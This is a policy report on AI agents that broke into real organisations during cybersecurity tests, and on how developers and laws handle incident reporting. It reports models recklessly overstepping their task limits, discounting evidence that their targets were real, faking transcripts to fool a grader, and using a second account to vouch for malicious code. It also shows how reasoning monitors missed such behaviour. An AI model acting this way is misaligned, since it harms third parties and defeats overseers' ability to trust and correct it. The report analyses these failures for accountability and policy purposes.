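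Anthropic's earlier search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company found a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

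All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a cybersecurity firm. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag, with no limits on where it could look. The three incidents from the first report went as follows:

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its surroundings were real |
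|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Kept telling itself that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Decided at first that it was in a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |

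In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had arguably been reasonable to believe what they were told. By September it had changed its view, concluding that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

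Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This suggests that Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly, but during the incident interpreted it in whatever way let it continue the task.

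The most encouraging result in the July report was that the internal research model, Anthropic's most recent, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic had taken some comfort from this. But when it used the same method to rerun parts of that incident, the model usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic's findings also give some reason to doubt OpenAI's confidence in monitoring. OpenAI's agents often wrote openly that they were attacking a real company, which made them easy to catch. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that nothing was real. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. A company that relies only on reading a model's reasoning could therefore miss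 an incident in which the model mistakes real systems for fake ones.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its monitoring had neglected tests, especially those run by other firms. It had watched some high-risk tests live but had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It paused its cybersecurity tests and its riskier reinforcement learning environments while it added safeguards. Outside testers must now check that each sandbox, or isolated computing environment, is sealed and that each task is possible. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements a model may discover are false, such as "You do not have internet access".

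### How little Meta and Google disclosed

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. According to Willison, The Information had broken the story, and Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) gives a similar cause. Meta would not provide more details of what the model did, according to an NPR broadcast transcribed by WUWM (2026). Meta's statement identifies a barrier that failed, but doesn't show whether the model realised that the company was real.

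Secondary records of the event disagree about its effects. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public database of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. One entry, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), describes changes to the other company's systems. A second entry for the same event, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), reports that no damage occurred. A count of the database's entries would include Meta's incident twice.

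Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular. Google knew about the incidents by July but didn't disclose them until The Wall Street Journal contacted it in September. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Gemini reportedly didn't retrieve any information. Google said it hadn't thought the incidents worth disclosing because they caused no harm and the model had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's systems.

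Three good outcomes are encouraging, but they are a poor reason for silence. Anthropic's internal model also stopped, and reruns showed that it usually wouldn't have. Google hasn't said whether it ran similar experiments. If Gemini does stop reliably, other developers would benefit from knowing how Google trained it.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found out | Public found out | First public source |
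|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Google | May | By July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to detect the earliest of its first three incidents and disclosed it six days later. Google took at most three months to detect its incidents, then waited at least seven weeks to disclose them. Anthropic's delay was mostly a failure of monitoring, but much of Google's came from choosing not to disclose what it had already found. Readers could not see this difference in a report that gave only the dates of the event and of publication.

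### What a useful incident report contains

These cases suggest that every report should cover six items. Each item helps alignment researchers work out why the model acted as it did and security teams find the barrier that failed.

| Item | What alignment researchers learn | What security teams learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the event, detection and disclosure | Which version of the model and which stage of training to examine | How long the alarms failed, or how long people ignored them |
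| The model and its permissions | Whether it had its normal safety training | Which systems it could reach and which safeguards were off |
| Its instructions | Whether it disobeyed, misunderstood or did as it was told | Whether a limit existed only in the prompt |
| Any concealment | Whether it knew that people would object | Which records they can still trust |
| Who was affected | How far it was willing to go, and whether it stopped | Who needs to repair systems or replace passwords |
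| What the company fixed | Whether the company changed the model or only its surroundings | Whether the failed barrier now works |

Accounts of these incidents can easily leave out the models' exact instructions, which readers would find hard to guess. A letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) says that in each company's incident the models got online and acted "without specific tasking direction". But Anthropic had told its models to break into a computer and had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. OpenAI had clearly instructed its agents to use only one flaw, and they tried very hard to get around that instruction. Disobeying a clear instruction is more worrying than reading a vague one too broadly, and a company can't fix disobedience by writing a better prompt.

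A report on permissions should also state whether the model was a helpful-only version, since such a model might attack a real company simply because nobody trained it to refuse. Anthropic's models had their normal safety training, so their behaviour is better evidence about the versions that customers use.

An incident report should state whom the model tried to deceive and about what, not just whether it concealed anything, because a model can be open with its developer while it deceives others. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code.

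The section on fixes should include a new test of the model. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The drop is real progress, but the remaining 30% shows that Anthropic still depends on its barriers. Without these figures, a reader might assume that retraining had solved the problem.

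A company can establish most of these facts within days, but establishing the model's motives takes longer. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an explanation within ten days of discovery and had changed it within two months. They were right to publish early, since other developers needed the warning, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for its own incidents. But a first report should present any claim about motive as provisional, and legal deadlines for reporting should allow for a later analysis.

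That analysis should also explain how the motives arose from training, as The Decoder reports METR has proposed. METR would prefer independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them. Anthropic has made outside review easier by releasing the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check whether the model really discounted the evidence.

### Why the number of incidents can mislead

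Incident counts are a poor basis for ranking companies, as Anthropic's figures show. Its first review found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about 43 per million. After the fourth incident, the total was seven runs among roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 0.015 per million. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, even though Anthropic had found one more incident, because the first search covered tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, while the second included a huge amount of other work.

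Incident counts also depend on the unit used. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident but involved about 700 agents. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 test attempts, a far higher rate than Anthropic's, but it had given the agents internet access and also counted unsuccessful attacks.

Even if a company always used the same definitions, a rise in the incidents it finds could mean that its models behaved worse, that staff used them more, or that monitoring improved. The table shows three invented explanations for a rise from 10 incidents found in one quarter to 40 in the next. Each assumes that monitoring catches every incident in the sessions it covers, and that incidents are equally common in monitored and unmonitored sessions.

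| Invented example | First quarter | Next quarter: more use | Next quarter: better detection | Next quarter: worse behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 2 million | 8 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Share of sessions monitored | 25% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Incidents found | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Incidents found per million sessions | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Incidents found per million monitored sessions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
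| Estimated incidents, including unmonitored sessions | 40 | 160 | 40 | 160 |

The count is 40 in all three cases. Dividing it by the total number of sessions shows the effect of more use, but only dividing it by the number of monitored sessions distinguishes better detection from worse behaviour. Publishing only the count would discourage the company from monitoring more, because extending monitoring to every session would make it look just as bad as if its models had become four times as likely to misbehave.

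A steady rate isn't always reassuring, though. In the example with more use, the models behave no worse than before, but the estimated number of incidents rises from 40 to 160. For the outside organisations that agents might break into, this is as bad as the case in which behaviour deteriorated. Companies should publish the total number of sessions as well as the rate.

Real monitors also miss some incidents, so companies should publish their catch rate on planted misbehaviour alongside these figures.

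The riskiest work may also be the least monitored, as it was at OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose that 95% of a company's sessions are ordinary coding, with 10 incidents per million sessions, and the other 5% are cybersecurity tests, with 2,000 per million. The overall rate is about 110 per million. A company that monitored only the coding sessions would report 10 per million and could truthfully say that it monitored 95% of its sessions. To prevent this, companies would need to report sessions, coverage and incidents separately for each type of work.

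## What California, New York and the European Union require developers to report

The three main sets of rules for frontier developers require some reporting on incidents and on the risks of internal use, mostly in confidence to an authority. None of them requires a company to report its sessions, monitoring coverage and incidents for each type of work.

California's rules come from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. New York's RAISE Act copies most of its text. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's rules are in its AI Act, and a code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, as CSET explains, but a company that doesn't sign it must comply with the Act in another way.

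| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
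| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Part of a report on each model, updated at least every six months |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who has to report

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

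Every frontier developer has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a model when releasing it. Only large developers, a category based on revenue, must also publish a safety framework or report on internal use. A company that had raised billions from investors but had no revenue could therefore run a very powerful model internally without sending California any summary of the risk.

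New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

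The EU's rules on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, apply regardless of a developer's revenue. They have covered new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not demand information or recall models until August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before the rules began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

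### What the public sees and what only the authorities see

In both states, a large developer must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the capabilities it would consider dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights and its approach to internal use of its models. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe each "in detail". With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

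Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could later use the original to check whether the company had removed a trade secret or just something embarrassing.

A company must report on a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and access mainly for testing or development doesn't count. No such report is due for a model that only staff use. For those models, the law relies on the summaries that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

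SB 53 allows California's office to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries of internal risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets New York's office share both incident reports and summaries of internal risk with other government bodies. New York could therefore more easily alert a federal agency to a worrying internal model before an incident occurs.

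The EU code requires developers to give the authority much more information, but guarantees less of it to the public. A signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted Model Report, unless national security law requires redactions. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so the office can examine raw evidence as well as scores. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and allows them to remove sensitive material from it.

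This information helps only if the authorities have people who can interpret it. The independent experts who led drafting of the chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with better pay and faster hiring. New York will charge large developers the cost of running its office. California's law has no such fee, but the state's emergency office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53.

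### What the rules require about internal use

SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". It doesn't define "internal use" or specify what an assessment must contain. A company could probably comply with a page stating that it had followed its framework and found the risk low.

A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine. But the company writes the framework, and Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for it. A company that makes vague promises is therefore less likely to break the law than one that makes demanding ones. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises a related worry that the quarterly summaries could become a formality that improves nobody's understanding.

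The EU code is more specific about automated research. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, and expects to use it, in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how more advanced models might differ. The state laws impose no comparable duty. A regulator that received these plans from several companies could anticipate automation that most figures on research agents would show only after it had happened.

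The code also calls for information about changes that could weaken safeguards, such as a less readable chain of thought. METR's reassuring findings about monitoring might no longer hold after such a change, and the AI Office should learn of it even if the public doesn't.

Timing is the code's main weakness. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Staff could already have been using the model for months. The six-monthly updates apply only to the company's most capable models on the market. If a company never sold its best model in Europe, it might never have to send the office a full report on it, though it would have to mention its plans for more advanced models when reporting on the ones it did sell.

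Delaney and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers purely internal use, although the code defines "use" to include use by the company itself. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor the code specifies which information about internal deployments a company should disclose or make public.

### How the IAPS guide would fill the gaps

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) so that a company could satisfy all three sets of rules with one report. The report would cover the dangers of a misbehaving model and a rogue employee. For each, the company would present evidence about means, motive and opportunity, the three headings METR used in its assessment of four companies.

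| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving model | Test scores, contribution to real research, ability to reason covertly | Conduct when it seems unwatched, cheating in training, past misbehaviour | Permissions, monitoring, results of attacks on the safeguards |
| Rogue employee | Extra danger compared with using public models | Vetting, records of security violations | Number of people with each level of access, logging |

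The headings matter because the three kinds of argument hold for different lengths of time. A company that calls a model safe because it lacks the skill to do harm will have to abandon that argument as its models improve. An argument from lack of opportunity can last longer, but only if people keep testing the safeguards by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the end, since a very capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also the hardest to measure, because models sometimes only pretend to be aligned.

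A quarterly summary organised this way would be much harder to reduce to "we found the risk low". Under means, for example, the company would report how much compute went to experiments that AI designed and coded, and how much went to those that people designed and coded. If it surveyed staff, it would check how long they spent on each question, as a sign of how seriously they answered. Under motive, it would report how the model behaved in staged situations where it seemed to have an unmonitored chance to act against the company.

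The guide also deliberately sets a low threshold for reporting misbehaviour. An agent that went online without permission, as one did at OpenAI in May 2026, would belong in the next report even though it harmed nobody. A regulator with such a report might have asked about OpenAI's message boards before the attack on Hugging Face.

The guide has no legal force, and companies may omit evidence if they explain why it would be uninformative. New York could make parts of the guide binding without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets its office write rules and consider further reporting requirements. SB 53 does not give California's emergency office similarly broad power.

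### Which incidents count, and how quickly

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York has the same 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline is 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred.

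The deadlines matter less than the definition, which is the same in both states. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
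- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report the theft to California or New York. This is a serious omission from both states' rules, because theft is the simplest danger from an unreleased model.

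California concluded that the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the reporting threshold either, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody died, and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion. Whether the attack fits the fourth category is more arguable, because some agents faked their transcripts to fool a grader. The law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. The deception would still count only if the faked transcripts showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgement first.

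The EU code covers more. Its deadlines depend on what happened and run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

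OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026. If the EU code applied to that research model, a first report was due by 25 July. If the attack had counted as a critical safety incident, California's deadline would have been 4 August, and New York's would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so the deadlines would have made little difference to how soon people heard. They would have mattered more for Google, which knew about three similar incidents by July and disclosed them in September.

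The code also sets better requirements for what reports contain. A Californian report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The code requires the first report to cover the chain of events, the people affected and the company's response. The company can provide a root cause analysis later, including the inputs the model received and the safeguards that failed. It must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting in stages suits incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where both companies revised their first explanations. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

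### Capable models below the threshold

A definition based on training compute is simple, but it leaves out many of the models that matter. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, by the company's own account, so neither state's law treats them as frontier models. One larger model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, but most of the duties would still apply only to the larger model:

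| SB 53 provision | Does it reach a smaller model at a covered company? |
|---|---|
| Published safety framework | No |
| Report when the company releases the model | No |
| Quarterly summary of internal risk | No |
| Incident report | No, though the law encourages one |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes |

Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, so outsiders may notice little difference. But if a card for a model below the threshold contained false statements, California could not use SB 53 to fine the company for them.

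The laws count any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning together with the original training run, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting training into stages. A model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations at first and 4 × 10²⁵ in later training would be over it. But the laws don't mention distillation. A company could train a large model, distil it into a smaller one, and do most of its research with the smaller one, which the laws might not cover.

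Better methods will widen the gap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations will need only 10²⁵ after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 6} \approx 1.3 \text{ years}$$

The Reason Foundation assumes a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, so the same drop would take about four and a half years. At either rate, a fixed threshold would eventually exempt models as capable as those lawmakers had in mind when they chose it.

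The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so it would probably cover most of the Claude models that the states miss, but it could also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, adding capability tests, or letting companies quickly show that a model shouldn't be covered. Raising the threshold without the other changes would exclude models that should be covered, as the states' threshold does.

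In October 2025, when outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could put riskier models below that threshold. California partly anticipated this problem in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. Outsiders would struggle to verify compute, given that they had greatly overestimated Anthropic's.

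Delaney and colleagues' scope rule avoids the problem because it depends on whether an internal system is riskier than anything the company has released. They would still want a brief report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to comply with the law. But a company would have to judge the risk of its own systems, which is harder to enforce than a compute threshold. A sensible compromise would be to use compute and revenue to decide which companies the law covers, then require each one to report on its most capable internal models, however little compute they took.

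New York will at least make it clearer which companies think they are covered. A large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and faces a $1,000 fine for each day the statement is late. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statements don't have to name the models or give their training compute.

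### Employees who report concerns

When a summary is vague or a model falls below the threshold, an employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities what is missing. SB 53 bans frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

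However, an employee is covered only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who noticed that nobody was monitoring a training run might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report a violation of the law, but it may not protect a report about an unmonitored run, which may be dangerous without being illegal.

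The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections and does not require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU code lists non-retaliation and anonymous staff surveys as examples of a healthy risk culture, which is weaker than banning retaliation. The experts who wrote the chapter thought existing European whistleblower protections were too limited and recommended a dedicated channel to the AI Office.

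### Fines, lawsuits and subpoenas

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Only the attorney general can seek the fine, and only from large developers, so a smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

Outsiders can't tell how well companies have complied, because the summaries and incident reports are confidential. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual report that anonymises and combines the details of incidents. There may be few to combine, because only a handful of companies are covered and the definition of an incident is very narrow. New York's first report isn't due until 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment report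 that Chen worked on, concludes that California still has to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

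California also used other powers to get information it had not obtained through SB 53. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security and risks. On 16 November, Bonta sued the company over the hacking of Hugging Face. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) and Holtzclaw's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) both report that he blames the attack on a lack of safeguards in the company's products. A lawsuit can bring internal records into open court, whereas the quarterly summaries are not made public.

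The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also used its legal powers to demand information from developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

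The commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. It doesn't have to show that a model took 10²⁶ operations to train or that an incident killed anyone, and it can compare a company's public claims about safety with its internal documents. It can also question the people who made the decisions, which a quarterly summary doesn't allow. But these demands came after models had broken into other organisations' systems, and they don't require the companies to keep reporting once the investigation ends. The commission also has to know which documents to ask for, and a regular report on monitoring coverage could have shown it which training runs to ask about.

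## US proposals and voluntary commitments on automated research

No federal law yet requires frontier developers to report regularly on automated research. In January 2024, the government used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry, to collect information privately from developers. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent but never finalised it, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a 2026 report by Fist, Khan and colleagues from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Advocates, OpenAI and members of Congress have since proposed new duties, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

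### Quarterly filings to a federal regulator

The most detailed plan comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In October 2026 it proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), had already described how such a requirement could work. It draws on the rules for companies listed on US stock markets, which must file a financial report every quarter and announce important events within four business days.

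| What the developer would disclose | To whom | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of automation and human review | Regulator, in confidence | Every quarter |
| Material changes in automation, and any safeguards they trigger | Regulator, in confidence | Within four business days |
| Summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight | Public | Not specified |
| Safety framework | Regulator, which publishes it | When first due, then kept up to date |
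| Test results for released models | Public | At release |
| Risk reports | Public | Regularly |
| Safety incidents | Regulator | Promptly |

The main measure in the quarterly filings would be the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work their agents had done, would only supplement it. That is sensible, given how little METR could conclude from Anthropic's staff survey. Compute figures can mislead too, but an auditor can at least check them against the company's records.

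Each company would also report what share of its agents' output a person examined, and whether that review met a test of meaningful oversight. The test requires that reviewers can step in before an agent's work enters the rest of the research, and that they have enough time to assess each action and enough information to check that the system is safe. The review rules must also leave people in control of decisions. The condition about time may be the most useful, because checking it takes little more than arithmetic. For example, a company whose reviewers each receive 400 pieces of agents' work in an eight-hour day could truthfully report that people reviewed everything, but it should fail the test because they would have only 72 seconds for each piece.

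ARI would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company that met both thresholds would have to file even if it had no revenue. The filings would cover the company's whole research effort, so a developer with one very large model would also have to report the work it gives to smaller models, which is work the state laws mostly don't cover. A company whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ operations would not have to file. ARI recommends that the regulator review that number on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

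The four-day deadline needs a clearer starting point. In ARI's main text, the four days start when the company discovers a material change, but in its summary table they start at the change itself. If Anthropic had recognised on 24 February 2026, when staff first got Mythos Preview, that the model would materially change its research, its filing would have been due on 2 March, five weeks before the public announcement. If Anthropic had needed a month to recognise this, the filing would have been due in late March counting from discovery, but would already have been overdue counting from the change. Counting from discovery is fairer because staff need time to learn what a new model can do, but it is also easier to abuse.

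A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This partly answers the worry that companies will stop looking for bad news. It doesn't remove the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, because ARI would also require each framework to include conditions for stopping work, and a truthful filing could show that the company had met those conditions.

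### What the Institute for Progress would leave to the companies

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues wrote their report partly in response. They think the risks are serious but uncertain, so they looked for early policies that would be worth having even if the risks turn out to be low. Their five criteria are that a policy should:

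1. target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse

Two of the report's 23 recommendations deal directly with transparency. One is that Congress should require disclosure about risk management and incidents, and protect whistleblowers. The other is that Congress should make companies publish their model behaviour specifications, which describe the values and rules they train their models to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs. These documents help outsiders work out whether an agent involved in an incident broke its developer's rules or followed bad ones.

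Fist and colleagues also want companies to publish information on research progress and internal activity, but they oppose making this a legal requirement. Their list of voluntary disclosures is longer than ARI's. It includes how much of a company's progress came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, better data or distillation, how the company divided its compute, and how often people intervened in each type of task. A breakdown of progress that included distillation would have settled part of the argument about how Anthropic trained its models with so little compute.

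The report answers commercial and geopolitical objections by arguing that leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the general technical facts. Companies could keep real breakthroughs secret, especially where foreign rivals lack the knowledge. The report also notes, as precedent, that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, data and training in 2020, and that Google published research in 2022 on how compute and data affect a model's abilities. But companies have since become more secretive as the commercial stakes have risen sharply.

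The voluntary approach also does badly on the report's fourth criterion. A company that publishes alone, as Anthropic did with its training compute, helps its rivals and learns nothing from them. ARI's filings avoid most of this problem because every covered company must file and competitors don't see the results. ARI does worse on the fifth criterion because it would give the government new powers to halt development.

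### Why better indicators may not settle the dispute

All of these schemes require deciding what to measure. Toner and colleagues recommend collecting evidence on AI's broad abilities, its performance on research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies.

They arrange research tasks as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and evidence of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation. They therefore suggest measuring how quickly models advance through the lower rungs.

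Inside companies, they would compare the compute used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments, as would Delaney and colleagues, and ask what share of improvements an AI system would deserve first authorship for. Hiring is another clue, since a company that dismissed junior engineers while recruiting research scientists would probably expect AI to take over engineering first.

Even good data may not settle whether to expect runaway progress. In Toner and colleagues' example, models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic takes this as evidence of a basic limit, while someone who expects rapid progress blames clumsy software. If agents automate more tasks every month, the sceptic can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check.

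One of the models of progress in the workshop report is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, which shows how hard the measurement problem is. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The largest possible speed-up is

$$\text{maximum speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

If AI does half the work, research can go at most twice as fast. At 95% the limit is 20 times as fast, and at 99% it is 100 times. An error of four percentage points in the share of automated work hardly changes the limit when AI does half the work, but could change it fivefold near full automation. Figures on that share would therefore be least useful for estimating speed at high levels of automation, when speed matters most.

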